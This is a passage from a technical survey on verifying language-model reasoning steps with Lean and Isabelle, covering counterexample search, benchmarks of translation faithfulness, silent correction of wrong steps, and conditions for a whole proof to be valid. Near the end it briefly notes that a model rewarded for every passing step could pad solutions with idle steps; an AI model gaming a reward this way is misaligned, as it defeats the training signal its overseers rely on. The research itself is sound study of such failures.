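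*FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for translations of model reasoning into Lean, builds this kind of negation automatically. It gives both the statement and its negation to a 7-billion-parameter prover, which gets two attempts at each. The verdict is "proved" if the prover proves the statement, "refuted" if it proves the negation, and "inconclusive" if it proves neither.

A refutation applies to the formal statement, so the original step may be correct but badly translated. In the shirt example, a prover can refute the mistranslated theorem even though the solver's answer of 36 dollars is right.

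### Quickcheck and Nitpick

Isabelle has two tools that search for counterexamples. Quickcheck tests a claim on many concrete values. Nitpick looks for a small finite model, an assignment of values that makes the assumptions true and the claim false. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) explains that Nitpick turns this search into a problem for a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula built from true-or-false variables can be made true. Nitpick is better suited than Quickcheck to set theory and logic, and does especially well on finite combinatorial problems.

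The user's guide to Nitpick, *Picking Nits* (Blanchette, 2025), has an example that resembles a common slip in a proof, an inequality that points the wrong way. With the assumptions written out in Isar style, it looks like this:

```
lemma
  fixes i j m n :: int
  assumes "i ≤ j" and "n ≤ m"
  shows "j*m + i*n ≤ j*n + i*m"
  nitpick
```

Nitpick finds the counterexample i = 0, j = 1, m = 1 and n = 0. Both assumptions hold for these values, but the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. Unlike a failed proof, a counterexample like this also gives the solver information it can use.

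Searching for counterexamples can be quick. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023), which formalizes logics of obligation in Isabelle, reports that Nitpick found 40 models or countermodels in 15 seconds. Sledgehammer took 95 seconds to prove 34 formulas and verify 6 implications. The two tools worked on different problems, so the times are only roughly comparable.

Nitpick has trouble with infinite types. It replaces the natural numbers with a finite set, such as 0 to 49, and treats everything outside the set as undefined. Blanchette's guide gives the example of the false claim that n and n + 1 are both even for some natural number n. Nitpick can check the numbers up to 49 but can't rule out that a larger one satisfies the claim, so it reports only a "potentially spurious" counterexample. If the claim is limited to numbers up to 49, the counterexample is genuine. Its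 support for real numbers is rudimentary, which matters for word problems with prices or fractions.

A step can be false even if Nitpick finds no counterexample. Another example in the guide is the false claim that every property holds of the function that adds 1 to a number. Nitpick finds no counterexample because it only considers finite sets of numbers. The largest number in such a set has no successor, so the function is never fully defined.

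Nitpick can also give a counterexample to a true statement. Van Rijnswou described a case on the Isabelle mailing list involving a lemma about fractions, that a · (1/b) = a/b when b isn't 0. One of the supposed counterexamples was a = 2 and b = 2, for which both sides are 1. Sledgehammer proved the lemma. A pipeline can guard against this by putting the values back into the claim and having Isabelle prove that it fails for them. For the step about x² = 9, Isabelle would have to prove that (−3)² = 9 and that −3 ≠ 3.

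Isabelle can search for a proof and a counterexample at the same time. *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* (2020) attributes the good response rates in its work on legal arguments to this. Isabelle's `try` command combines proof methods, Quickcheck and reduced versions of Nitpick and Sledgehammer, but Blanchette wrote on the mailing list that it seemed to use too much processor time to be useful. For thousands of steps, running `simp` first, then a short counterexample search, and Sledgehammer only on the remaining steps would probably take less processor time.

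### Why some steps must stay undecided

Even with all these tools, some steps will be neither proved nor refuted. Higher-order logic is undecidable, so no program can settle every claim in it, however long it runs. In practice, the time limit is the first obstacle. The prover may not find a proof of a true claim in time, and a false claim may have only counterexamples that are too large for Nitpick.

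Counting undecided steps as wrong penalizes correct steps for being difficult, while counting them as right lets errors through in the parts of an argument where a reader most needs help. A pipeline can leave these steps out of training data, but this tilts the data toward easy steps, much as FoVer's format filter does.

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to help find the first wrong step in a proof written in ordinary language. It divides the proof into small inferences, and a language model estimates how suspicious each one is. The prover tries to prove the Lean translations of inferences that look sound, and for those that look wrong it tries to prove the negation or find a counterexample. The system counts timeouts and doubtful translations as inconclusive, not as errors.

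On 350 olympiad-style problems, FaithSieve correctly identified the first wrong step, or recognized that there was none, in 81.4% of the proofs. GPT-5.4, the language model FaithSieve uses, scored 72.3% when it only read the proofs. When Wang and colleagues relaxed the requirements for a faithful translation, FaithSieve's score fell to 70.9%, so formal evidence about the wrong statement eliminated the improvement over reading alone.

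### SAFE

SAFE, the system in *Safe*, uses patterns in the Lean results for a whole solution to choose among several answers. It doesn't determine whether a failed step is wrong. The solver writes in ordinary language without adapting to the checker.

A language model first splits the finished solution into steps. For each step, GPT-4o receives the problem and the earlier steps and either writes a Lean theorem that would justify the step or answers that no check is needed. It must write a theorem for any step with a calculation, however simple. In one example, the step says that ax + 3 and x − 5 must be equal at x = 2, and so a = −3. The theorem takes the two conditions as assumptions and a = −3 as its goal. Lean then checks the syntax, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, gets up to 16 attempts at a proof. Each step ends up in one of four states:

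- **No check needed.** The step only repeats or summarizes, for example.
- **Translation failed.** There is no valid Lean statement, either because the translator made mistakes or because the step is hard to express in Lean.
- **Proved.** Lean accepts a proof of the statement.
- **Not proved.** The statement is valid Lean, but all the proof attempts failed.

The prover never tries to prove a step's negation, so none of these states means "refuted". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a correct step can be marked "not proved" if the translation is wrong or the prover runs out of attempts.

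To deal with this noise, a very small neural network, an LSTM, takes the sequence of states and gives the solution a score between 0 and 1. About 2,000 solutions, labeled by whether the final answer was right, were enough to train it. Its input doesn't include the mathematics, so it can only learn which patterns of states tend to go with right answers.

SAFE then combines this score with one from an existing process reward model. Liu and colleagues call the formal check retrospective because it tests whether a step is justified by what came before, and the reward model prospective because it typically predicts whether the solution will reach the right answer. SAFE multiplies the two scores with a weighting, so a very low score on either counts heavily against a solution.

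The table shows how often the answer chosen from five solutions was right on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Math-Shepherd is the strongest of the existing reward models on this test.

| MATH-500 | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 50.5% | 24.8% | 78.9% | 39.3% |
| Math-Shepherd alone | 58.1% | 34.7% | 79.8% | 49.7% |
| Lean states alone | 55.1% | 33.0% | 78.9% | 48.2% |
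| Best pair of ordinary reward models | 59.6% | 35.6% | 79.8% | 50.1% |
| SAFE | 60.0% | 36.3% | 80.4% | 52.4% |
| At least one of the five right | 70.8% | 48.9% | 87.8% | 62.6% |

The Lean states do surprisingly well alone, considering that each step contributes only one of four symbols. But much of SAFE's advantage over a single reward model could come from combining two scores of any kind. SAFE beats the best pair of ordinary reward models by less than one point, or about two to four problems, for three of the four solvers, and by 2.3 points for DeepSeek-Math. SAFE also came first on grade-school problems for all four solvers, by at most one point, and on college-level problems for three of them.

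It also takes four to eight times as many model calls per step as a process reward model. Liu and colleagues found that for a weak solver such as Llama 3, using that computation to sample more solutions may be better.

### What the FormalStep dataset shows about failures

Liu and colleagues also released the Lean statements from one run as a dataset called FormalStep. Llama 3.1 solved 500 MATH problems several times, which gave 43,652 steps. Of these, 30,809 (71%) became valid Lean statements. The prover proved 25,017 of them (81%) and left the other 5,792 unproved.

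Some of the failures must come from bad translations. When GPT-4o-mini compared the statements with the original steps, it rated 80.9% as well aligned and 18.6% as poorly aligned. Failure rates also varied by subject, with the prover succeeding on 82% of the number theory statements but only 72% of the geometry statements. Liu and colleagues note that Lean can have trouble expressing geometry.

Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 40.4% of the unproved steps. A failure is therefore a weak sign of a mistake. The 40.4% is not a false-alarm rate, since a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step. Part of the gap may also be due to problem difficulty, because harder problems produce both more wrong answers and statements that are harder to prove.

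### VeriCoT and missing premises

Outside mathematics, a step often fails because it relies on an unstated premise. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) looks for such premises before rejecting a step. It translates each step into first-order logic, and the solver Z3 tests whether the step follows from the facts already established. If the step neither follows from those facts nor contradicts them, a language model proposes premises from the source text or from common sense. The system discards any premises that conflict with the established facts, and Z3 tests the step again.

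In one example, Charlie was born in 2005, and one step is the claim that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow by logic alone, because no stated premise connects birth years with ages. The language model supplies the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the step then passes.

VeriCoT sorts failures into three categories:

| Category | Meaning | Example |
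|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded | No acceptable premises make the step follow | The text says that the mouse eats the tiger. The step adds that no other animal eats anything. |
| Contradiction | The step conflicts with established facts | A channel lets through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of mass). The step says that it carries larger ones. |
| Untranslatable | The system can't express the step in its logic | "There might be jurisdictional implications" |

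The first two categories are easy to confuse. Feng and colleagues write that their system would report a contradiction if the step had said "at most 15". But "at most 15" is compatible with "at most 18", so by their own definitions the step should count as ungrounded.

The results below cover logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about tax law (SARA). The last row follows from the others.

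| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that pass without the premise search | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Solutions that pass with it | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Right answers, all solutions | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Right answers, solutions that pass | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Right answers, solutions that fail | 61% | 80% | 79% |

Almost everything fails to check without the premise search. With the search, a pass is good evidence of a right answer on the logic puzzles. On the other two datasets, a failure is very weak evidence of a wrong answer, since about four in five of the failed solutions still had the right answer. Most failures were ungrounded steps.

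The premise search risks letting the language model supply whatever the step needs. In the Charlie example, the premise for the opening step is identical to the step itself. This repetition is fine when the source text states the fact, but in a mathematical proof the premise would assume what the step was supposed to show. Feng and colleagues therefore have a language model judge the premises. It accepted 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises, depending on the dataset, and found 77% to 81% of them necessary.

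They also showed the model its failed steps and asked it to revise the solution. Pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%, but the share of correct answers barely changed (74.1%, 82.0% and 81.4%). In the tax example, the model deleted the sentence about jurisdiction, which the conclusion didn't need. Such revisions make a solution easier to check but don't make its answer more likely to be correct.

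Passing solutions were somewhat more useful as training data. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 51.1% of the logic puzzles correctly after training on solutions that had passed, compared with 47.3% after training on randomly chosen ones. On the biomedical questions, the difference was only about one point.

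## Does a formal step that passes say what the model wrote?

A passed step has stronger evidence behind it than a failed one, because Isabelle's kernel has accepted a proof of it. But the kernel checks only the formal statement, not whether it matches the English sentence. Suppose a model writes that 15 and 20 make 45, and the translator turns this into `(15::nat) + 30 = 45`. The step passes even though the model's arithmetic was wrong.

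A translation is faithful if the formal statement means the same as the original step, so a faithful translation of a wrong step is wrong in the same way.

### How a translation loses the meaning

*FaithformBench* distinguishes three kinds of unfaithful translation, apart from cases in which the translator produces nothing usable.

| Failure | Original step | Formal statement | Verdict on the step |
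|---|---|---|---|
| Error induction | Correct | False | Wrongly fails |
| Silent correction | Wrong | True | Wrongly passes |
| Semantic drift | Correct or wrong | Equally true or false, but with another meaning | Right by luck |

One case of error induction concerns the roots a, b and c of x³ + 3x − 1, whose cubes add up to 3. The translator kept only abc = 1 and dropped the condition that the numbers are roots. The numbers 1, −1 and −1 also have the product 1, but their cubes add up to −1, so the formal statement is false.

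In an extreme case of semantic drift, a translator would turn every correct step into 0 = 0 and every wrong step into 0 = 1. The proof assistant's verdicts would all be right, although the formal statements would have nothing to do with the steps.

The effect of an unfaithful translation depends on whether it makes the claim stronger or weaker. Dropping a condition, as in the example of the roots, makes the claim stronger. Correct steps may then fail, but a pass still supports the original step, because the stronger claim implies it. A weaker claim can pass even when the original is false. For example, "some number is larger than every number" is false, but swapping the quantifiers gives "for every number, some number is larger", which is true.

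*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) lists four common ways a translation changes meaning, which are swapped quantifiers, missing premises, overly general conclusions, and silent changes of type. These four account for 94% of the changes in meaning that people labeled in a pilot study. One leading translator changed the meaning in 19% of its outputs on graduate-level analysis.

### 12,784 steps, each with a wrong twin

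*FaithformBench* tests translators on wrong steps as well as correct ones. It was built in Lean from ProcessBench, whose solutions people had already checked for errors. The 1,179 error-free solutions it uses yielded 12,784 steps with a checkable claim, each paired with the earlier steps it depends on.

GPT-5.2 then wrote a wrong version of every step, with instructions to change as little as possible and to make the error look like a plausible slip, such as a lost coefficient or a wrong sign. Three language models judged 97.8% of the altered steps to be wrong. People checked a sample of 219 and agreed with GPT-5.2's judgments on 95.9%.

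Each translator under test receives both versions of every step. The prover tries to prove and to refute each translation, which gives three rates. The number of pairs, N, is 12,784.

- FNR, the false negative rate, is the number of correct steps whose translations the prover refutes, divided by N. It measures error induction.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the number of altered steps whose translations the prover proves, divided by N. It measures silent correction.
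- AFFR, the autoformalization failure rate, is the number of inputs of either kind that yield no valid Lean statement, divided by 2N.

A single score, the unfaithfulness lower bound, combines them:

UFLB = ½ · FNR + ½ · FPR + AFFR

UFLB halves FNR and FPR because each covers only one version of every step, while AFFR covers both. For example, suppose 1,000 pairs produce 50 refuted correct steps, 300 proved altered steps and 100 failed translations. Then FNR is 5%, FPR is 30% and AFFR is 5%, so UFLB is 22.5%, or 450 of the 2,000 inputs.

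The true share of unfaithful translations can be higher than the score. A statement that the prover can neither prove nor refute doesn't count as a failure, so a weak prover lowers the score. Semantic drift doesn't count either, and the translator that writes only 0 = 0 and 0 = 1 would get a perfect score of zero. A few altered steps are still true, which could raise the score slightly, but leaving out every altered step that the judges doubted changed no value by more than 0.01.

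FPR matters most when choosing a translator to check reasoning. UFLB is less suitable because it counts a missing translation, which the user can notice, as heavily as a silent correction, which looks like a successful check.

### Results for eight translators

Four of the translators are small models that their developers fine-tuned to write Lean statements. The other four are much larger general-purpose models.

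| Translator | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel | Fine-tuned, 8B | Lowest FNR, AFFR and UFLB of the fine-tuned models, but the highest FPR on the three harder datasets |
| StepFun | Fine-tuned, 7B | Second-lowest UFLB of the fine-tuned models |
| Kimina | Fine-tuned, 7B | UFLB well above StepFun's |
| Herald | Fine-tuned, 7B | UFLB well above StepFun's, with the most failed translations |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General | Lower UFLB than Goedel on all four datasets, and the most correct steps proved of the general models |
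| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | Lower UFLB than Goedel on all four datasets, and the most altered steps refuted of the general models |
| GPT-5.2 | General | Lower FPR than the fine-tuned models |
| Qwen Plus | General | Lower FPR than the fine-tuned models |

Among the fine-tuned models, the ones that best preserved correct steps also corrected the most errors. Cornish, Ghinassi and their colleagues, who built the benchmark, suggest this is because developers fine-tune the models to produce provable Lean statements, so the models learn to do so even when the input is wrong. Training on deliberately wrong steps might help, but the researchers haven't tested this.

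Part of the pattern may come from how FPR is calculated. A translator can't silently correct a step it fails to translate, but failed translations still count in N. Suppose one translator translates 95% of the wrong steps and another translates 60%, and each silently corrects 30% of those it translates. Their FPRs are 28.5% and 18%. Fewer failures don't have to come with more corrections, though, since the best of the general-purpose models had few of either.

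The comparison between the two groups isn't entirely fair. The prompt for the general-purpose models included an instruction not to correct mathematical errors, with a wrong sum as an example to copy faithfully. Their advantage could come from this instruction, their size, or their lack of special training.

Goedel did worse when the errors were simpler. In a second version of the test, a program altered the steps by fixed rules, such as changing the last number. On the three harder datasets, 9 to 11 percent of Goedel's translations of altered steps moved from refuted to proved. Goedel was probably better at detecting these errors, and so corrected more of them. The shift could instead come from altered steps that were still true, as when "17 is odd" becomes "13 is odd", but the other three translators were given the same steps, and their proved shares rose by at most 5 points.

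### How a false claim becomes provable

Few of the printed examples of silent correction involve an actual correction. More often, the translator lost the claim or changed its conditions.

| Altered step | Lean statement | Why it is provable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 54 = 118 | 2 × 54 = 108 (StepFun) | The translator wrote the right value |
| The segment's length is 12, when it is really 13 | 12 = 12 (GPT-5.2) | The geometry is gone |
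| Change = amount paid + total cost | The same equation, as both assumption and goal (Claude Opus 4.7) | The claim follows from itself |
| Three given unknowns satisfy three equations, one of them wrong | Some three numbers satisfy these equations (Qwen Plus) | The numbers no longer have to be the ones in the problem |
| 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | The same equation, for natural numbers n (Qwen Plus) | Lean rounds both fractions down to 0 |

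One example depends on the type given to x. In the original problem, x is a real number with 3ˣ = 5, and the correct step concludes that 3ˣ⁺² = 9 · 5 = 45. The altered step has 51 instead. Kimina declared x as a real number for the correct step but as a natural number for the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ = 3 and 3² = 9, so the prover could derive 51, or any other number, from the impossible assumption.

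This mistake would be even easier to make in Isabelle, where the exponent after `^` is always a natural number and real exponents need a different operator, `powr`. In the theorem below, Isabelle makes x a natural number without any declaration:

```
theorem
  assumes "(3::real) ^ x = 5"
  shows "(3::real) ^ (x + 2) = 51"
```

The method `simp` would probably fail here, because it would have to prove that no power of 3 equals 5. A stronger prover is more likely to find the contradiction. Strong provers reduce the number of correct steps that fail, but they also make some bad translations more likely to pass.

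### How much a pass is worth

The following numbers are an illustration, not results from any of the systems. Suppose that a share e of a model's steps are wrong, that a share a of the correct steps pass, and that a share s of the wrong steps pass because of silent correction. The share of passed steps that are wrong is then:

e · s / (e · s + (1 − e) · a)

With e = 10% and a = 80%, the results are:

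| Wrong steps that pass (s) | Passed steps that are wrong | Failed steps that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 36% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 35% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 31% |
| 50% | 6.5% | 22% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, wrong steps pass as often as correct ones, so a passed step is as likely to be wrong as an unchecked one. The row for 50% is easier to misread, because more than 93% of the passed steps are correct even though the check missed half of the errors.

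Real student proofs give a rough idea of s. In the LeanSide test, translation changed the meaning of 22 of the 117 wrong steps (19%). At most 19% were therefore silently corrected, since a changed step may still be false.

All of these measurements come from Lean. The tendency to correct errors silently should carry over to Isabelle, because it comes from how models translate, not from Lean's logic. It has already appeared there in the flawed drafts that Codex repaired for Jiang and colleagues. The exact rates are unlikely to carry over. Isabelle pipelines have mostly prompted general-purpose models instead of using fine-tuned translators, which should reduce silent correction, but many of those models were much smaller than the four in the benchmark.

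### Isabelle's conventions

Even a translation that copies every symbol can change the meaning, because some symbols work differently in Isabelle than in ordinary mathematics. Isabelle accepts both of these lemmas:

```
lemma "(3::nat) - 5 + 5 = 5" by simp
lemma "(7::real) / 0 = 0" by simp
```

The first holds because subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, as in Zhou and colleagues' example of 1 − 2 + 3. A solution in which someone goes into debt and then repays it would have the same problem.

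In Isabelle/HOL, division by zero gives zero because every function in higher-order logic must return some value. Suppose a model writes that (x² − 4)/(x − 2) = 0 has two solutions, 2 and −2. This is a common mistake, because the fraction is undefined at x = 2. In Isabelle, the fraction there is 0/0, which equals 0, so the wrong claim is provable and the correct claim, that −2 is the only solution, is false.

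Isabelle also treats an undeclared name as a variable. In a FoVer theorem, names such as `Simon_current_age` are variables that get their values only from the assumptions. If a step misspells one, Isabelle treats the misspelling as a new, unrelated variable, so a correct step usually fails. A false pass is unlikely, because Isabelle would have to prove the claim for every value of the new variable, including the intended one.

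An unknown name does more harm in an axiom. Suppose a file contains the axiom `Competition javelin_event` but doesn't declare `javelin_event`. In Isabelle, the axiom then means that everything of the same type as `javelin_event` is a competition, and far too much follows from it. This matters for files like those of Xu and colleagues, which state the explanation as an axiom.

Lean has the same conventions as Isabelle for subtraction and division by zero, but differs in ways that affect which mistakes go undetected. If no type is given, Lean normally treats a number such as 3 as a natural number, while Isabelle leaves the type open. Lean also accepts `/` between natural numbers and rounds down, which is how Qwen Plus's two fractions both became 0. Isabelle reports a type error for `/` between natural numbers, so the translator has to write `div` instead.

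### Jorge and Simon again

The FoVer problem about Jorge and Simon combines a wrong formula with one of these conventions. Jorge was 16 in 2005, and Simon is 24 years older, so Simon was 40 in 2005 and 45 in 2010. The theorem instead gives Simon's age in 2010 as 57 + (2010 − 2022 + 2005).

| How one reads the formula | Value in brackets | Simon's age in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural numbers, as in the theorem | 0 + 2005 = 2005 | 2,062 |
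| Integers | −12 + 2005 = 1993 | 2,050 |
| Without the stray 2005 | −12 | 45 |

Changing the type from natural numbers to integers would not fix the theorem, because the translator should not have added 2005. Removing only the 2005 would not fix it either, because 2010 − 2022 is 0 with natural numbers, which would make Simon 57 in 2010.

Kamoi and colleagues are right to label 57 + 83 as incorrect. But under the same assumptions, a step giving Simon's age as 45 would also have failed, and one giving it as 2,062 could have passed. The theorem's goal is 50, which matches none of the readings.

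### Contradictory assumptions and numerical checks

Zhou and colleagues' filter tries to prove `False` from a theorem's assumptions, so it could catch translations like Kimina's, where x is a natural number. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a Lean method for detecting the same problem in a finished proof. The method replaces the theorem's goal with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the goal, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other.

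Mei and Douglas added this test after a flawed theorem about the zeros of a special function passed earlier checks. A model had judged the translation faithful, but the assumptions about the zeros could not all be true. The placeholder test would miss Claude Opus 4.7's equation about change, because that proof works only if the goal matches the assumption.

They also flag theorems that a trivial proof method can finish. This check would catch 12 = 12, but it suits advanced mathematics better than word problems, where `simp` proves most correct steps.

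Numerical checks evaluate a formula at sample points. Mei and Douglas use them for a formal library of special functions, with a program that calculates both sides of each identity and compares the results. The check can miss errors at points it doesn't sample, such as a single value that the theorem should have excluded, and it doesn't apply to definitions, limits or infinite sums.

Their library is supposed to contain only true formulas, so a numerical mismatch always means there is a problem. In a model's chain of thought, a mismatch may just mean that the translator faithfully copied a wrong step. The check would therefore have to evaluate the original step too. At n = 0, the two fractions in Qwen Plus's example are 1/4 and 1/6, so the original step is false. If the prover proves the formal version, the translation can't be faithful.

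### Model judges

Mei and Douglas combine these mechanical tests with two judgments by language models. In one, GPT-5.5 compares the Lean statement with the original. In the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro translates the Lean statement, without its comments, back into English, and GPT-5.5 compares the result with the original. They accept a statement only if no check finds a problem.

| Dataset | Method | Accepted statements that are wrong | Correct statements flagged |
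|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | GPT-5.5 alone | 15.7% | 17.6% |
| Special functions | All checks | 4.8% | 45.1% |
| Graduate-level problems | GPT-5.5 alone | 4.4% | 11.4% |
| Graduate-level problems | All checks | 1.9% | 38.4% |
| ProofNet | GPT-5.5 alone | 14.8% | 8.0% |
| ProofNet | All checks | 9.2% | 14.7% |

The combined method accepts fewer wrong statements on all three datasets, but on two of them it also flags more than a third of the correct ones. That trade-off can be worthwhile for a library, where people review the flagged statements, but with thousands of steps in training data it would discard many good translations. The gain is largest on the special functions, the problems the method was designed for.

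The ProofNet labels come from *Ground False*, an audit of 367 formal statements from the benchmark. It found that 104 were false and another 100 were unfaithful in other ways. Published translations can therefore be unreliable references for such tests, because a correct new translation may be marked wrong for differing from them.

Finding the exact defect is harder than giving an overall verdict. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026), experts linked phrases in 460 mathematical texts to the corresponding parts of the Lean code and marked which links were faithful. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, found every defect in only 34.3% of the faulty items. In a second test, the models didn't receive the surrounding text, which made some items impossible to judge. The best model recognized only 28.2% of these items as impossible to judge.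 A single sentence from a solution is often hard to judge for the same reason, since "this" or "the remaining amount" refers to earlier steps.

Another method checks faithfulness without a reference or a model's verdict. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate a statement into formal language, back into English and into formal language again, then use a formal tool to test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. They tried this on Texas traffic and wildlife laws. It is less suited to wrong mathematical steps, because if the first translation turns 118 into 108, the later ones will probably keep 108 and the two formal versions will agree. Logical equivalence is also a weak test in mathematics, because any two provable statements are equivalent, even if they are about different things.

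### When a check makes translations worse

Xu and colleagues also study what happens when the judges that guide their system's revisions are imperfect. An extra check can reduce the number of wrong translations, but it can also increase it. If the new check rejects a correct translation, the system goes on to another version, which may be wrong and still pass.

They prove limits on this effect for a fixed sequence of candidate translations:

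m · w ≤ w′ ≤ w + c · f

Suppose that, without the new check, the system returns a wrong translation that passes on 20% of the problems and a correct one on 60%. If the new check accepts 30% of those wrong translations and rejects 10% of those correct ones, the system with the check returns a wrong translation on between 6% and 26% of the problems. A check that never rejects a correct translation can't increase the share of wrong ones.

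In the experiments, the most useful judge compared each formal statement with its source sentence. But the system kept any revision that brought the file closer to acceptance by the prover, even if a judge had flagged a change in meaning. A type fix could therefore introduce an error in meaning.

The Isabelle results depend heavily on how the source text is worded. On ProntoQA, whose arguments use simple, regular sentences, nearly every file was both accepted and judged faithful. On e-SNLI, which uses everyday sentences, no method had more than 66.3% of its files meet both conditions, even though Isabelle accepted nearly every file from the best methods. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the translations and made the final judgments of faithfulness, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

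## What else must hold before checked steps make a correct solution?

A solution can be wrong even if every step passes and every translation is faithful. Step-level checks test each claim separately, so they can miss mistakes in how the steps fit together.

### Five conditions

Write Γ for the theorem's assumptions, P₁ to Pₙ for the claims of the steps in order, and G for the goal. The steps prove the original problem if all of these conditions hold:

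1. Every step passes with a real justification, so no `sorry` remains.
2. Each step uses only Γ and the claims of earlier steps.
3. The solution discharges every temporary assumption, which means that its conclusion no longer depends on any of them.
4. The last step establishes G.
5. Γ and G match the problem.

P₁ follows from Γ alone. P₂ follows from Γ and P₁, so putting the proof of P₁ first gives a proof of P₂ from Γ alone. Repeating this for each step shows that Γ proves Pₙ and therefore G. Since Γ contains no leftover temporary assumptions and the formal theorem matches the problem, the problem's claim holds.

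The list doesn't require faithful translations of the intermediate steps. If the translator changes one of these steps, the theorem is still true, but the formal proof no longer shows that the written reasoning is right.

Breaking any one of the conditions can ruin a solution whose steps all pass:

| What goes wrong | Example | Why the steps still pass |
|---|---|---|
| A gap remains | "No number from 2 to 9 divides 91. So 91 is prime." The first sentence has only a `sorry`. | The second sentence follows from the first, but 91 is 7 · 13 |
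| Steps support each other in a circle | "n is even because n + 1 is odd. n + 1 is odd because n is even." | Each claim follows from the other, but n could be odd |
| An assumption stays open | "Assume that n is even. Then n² is even." The task was to prove this for any n. | The second sentence follows from the first, but n could be odd |
| The last step misses the goal | "3² = 9 and (−3)² = 9." The task was to prove that x² = 9 has exactly two real solutions. | Both equations are true, but they don't rule out a third solution |
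| The formal goal is a different claim | The problem asks for a proof that there are infinitely many primes. The formal goal is that every prime has a larger number. | The formal goal is true, but the larger number doesn't have to be prime |

Running the whole Isar proof once checks every condition except whether the formalization matches the problem. Isabelle records every `sorry`, each line can use only facts above it, and `qed` fails if any part of the goal is still open. Circular reasoning is mainly a risk in formats, such as JSON records, that let a model list each step's dependencies by name.

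### An assumption left open

Kamoi and colleagues describe a mistake that their step-by-step labels would miss. The premises are B, "if B then C" and "if C then A", and the task is to prove A. The solution derives C from the first two premises, assumes A, and then concludes A from that assumption.

The derivation of C is correct, the assumption needs no proof, and A follows from A. Each step therefore passes when the checker takes the earlier ones as given. The conclusion is also true, because A follows from C and the premise "if C then A", but the solution never uses that premise. The same steps would still pass if we deleted the premise from the problem, even though A would no longer follow.

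A whole-solution check catches the mistake. In Isar, the solution looks like this:

```
theorem
  assumes "B" and "B ⟶ C" and "C ⟶ A"
  shows "A"
proof -
  have "C" using assms by blast
  assume "A"
  then show "A" by simp
qed
```

Isabelle rejects the `show` line. With its assumption attached, the result is only "if A then A", which doesn't fit the goal A.

Kamoi and colleagues suggest checking both the individual steps and the whole solution, and labeling the final step as wrong when only the whole-solution check fails. They could then include the proofs with temporary assumptions that they left out of their logic data. Labeling the final step is partly a convention, since a teacher might mark the unjustified "assume A" instead.

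### Contradiction, cases and induction

Proofs by contradiction, by cases and by induction depend on temporary assumptions. A sentence such as "suppose that n is odd" gives the prover nothing to prove, but it changes what the next few sentences mean. A checker that processes one sentence at a time must therefore track which assumptions are open at each point.

Isar records this with nested blocks. Inside a block with a temporary assumption H, Isabelle checks each step P as Γ, H ⊢ P. When the block closes, Isabelle removes H from the context and keeps only the conditional result "if H then P".

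Here is a proof by contradiction that n is even whenever n² is even:

```
theorem
  fixes n :: nat
  assumes "even (n^2)"
  shows "even n"
proof (rule ccontr)
  assume "odd n"
  then have "odd (n^2)" by simp
  then show False using assms by simp
qed
```

The rule `ccontr` changes the goal to deriving `False` from the assumption that n is odd. The `assume` line is legitimate here because it matches the new goal.

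Single steps in a proof by contradiction are hard to judge. If the theorem is true, the temporary assumption contradicts Γ, so every claim made under that assumption is provable, including nonsense such as n² = 7. A strong prover may then find the contradiction and use it to pass a bad step, as it may after a false step. Zhou and colleagues' filter for contradictory assumptions doesn't help, because it would flag every sound proof by contradiction.

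A proof by cases has a similar problem. To show that k(k + 1) is even, a solution might first suppose that k is even and then suppose that k is odd. If a checker keeps all the sentences in one flat list, both assumptions are in the context during the second case, and anything follows from them. Isar's `next` prevents this:

```
have "even (k * (k + 1))"
proof (cases "even k")
  case True
  then show ?thesis by simp
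next
  case False
  then have "even (k + 1)" by simp
  then show ?thesis by simp
qed
```

`next` closes the first block, so the assumption "k is even" is no longer available in the second case. The method `cases` also ensures that the two cases cover every k. If a solution uses its own case split, it has to prove that no other case exists. For a split into x > 0 and x < 0, that proof fails because x could be 0.

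In a proof by induction, the sentence "suppose that the claim holds for n" is easy to mistranslate. It refers to one fixed n, and the solution then derives the claim for n + 1. If the translator writes "for every n", it has assumed the whole theorem, and every later step passes the check. Isar's `induction` method avoids this by creating the blocks for the base case and the step from n to n + 1 itself, with n fixed and the hypothesis stated for that n.

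Written proofs don't always separate these parts clearly. Cabral and colleagues found a human-written proof that mixed up the base case and the inductive step, although its underlying idea was sound. Hu and colleagues plan to add support for structured proofs to StepProof.

### Valid steps that do nothing

A step can be correct and still contribute nothing to the solution. In Betty's problem, Isabelle would accept the statement that 100 is more than 50. Such steps don't make a proof wrong, but if a model earns a reward for every step that passes, it can increase its total reward by writing many of them.

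In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to avoid idle steps in logic puzzles. They use the solver Z3 instead of a proof assistant. The model alternates between English explanations and formulas, and Z3 classifies each formula z. Let D be the general rules of the puzzle, C its clues, and E the earlier steps that caused no contradiction.

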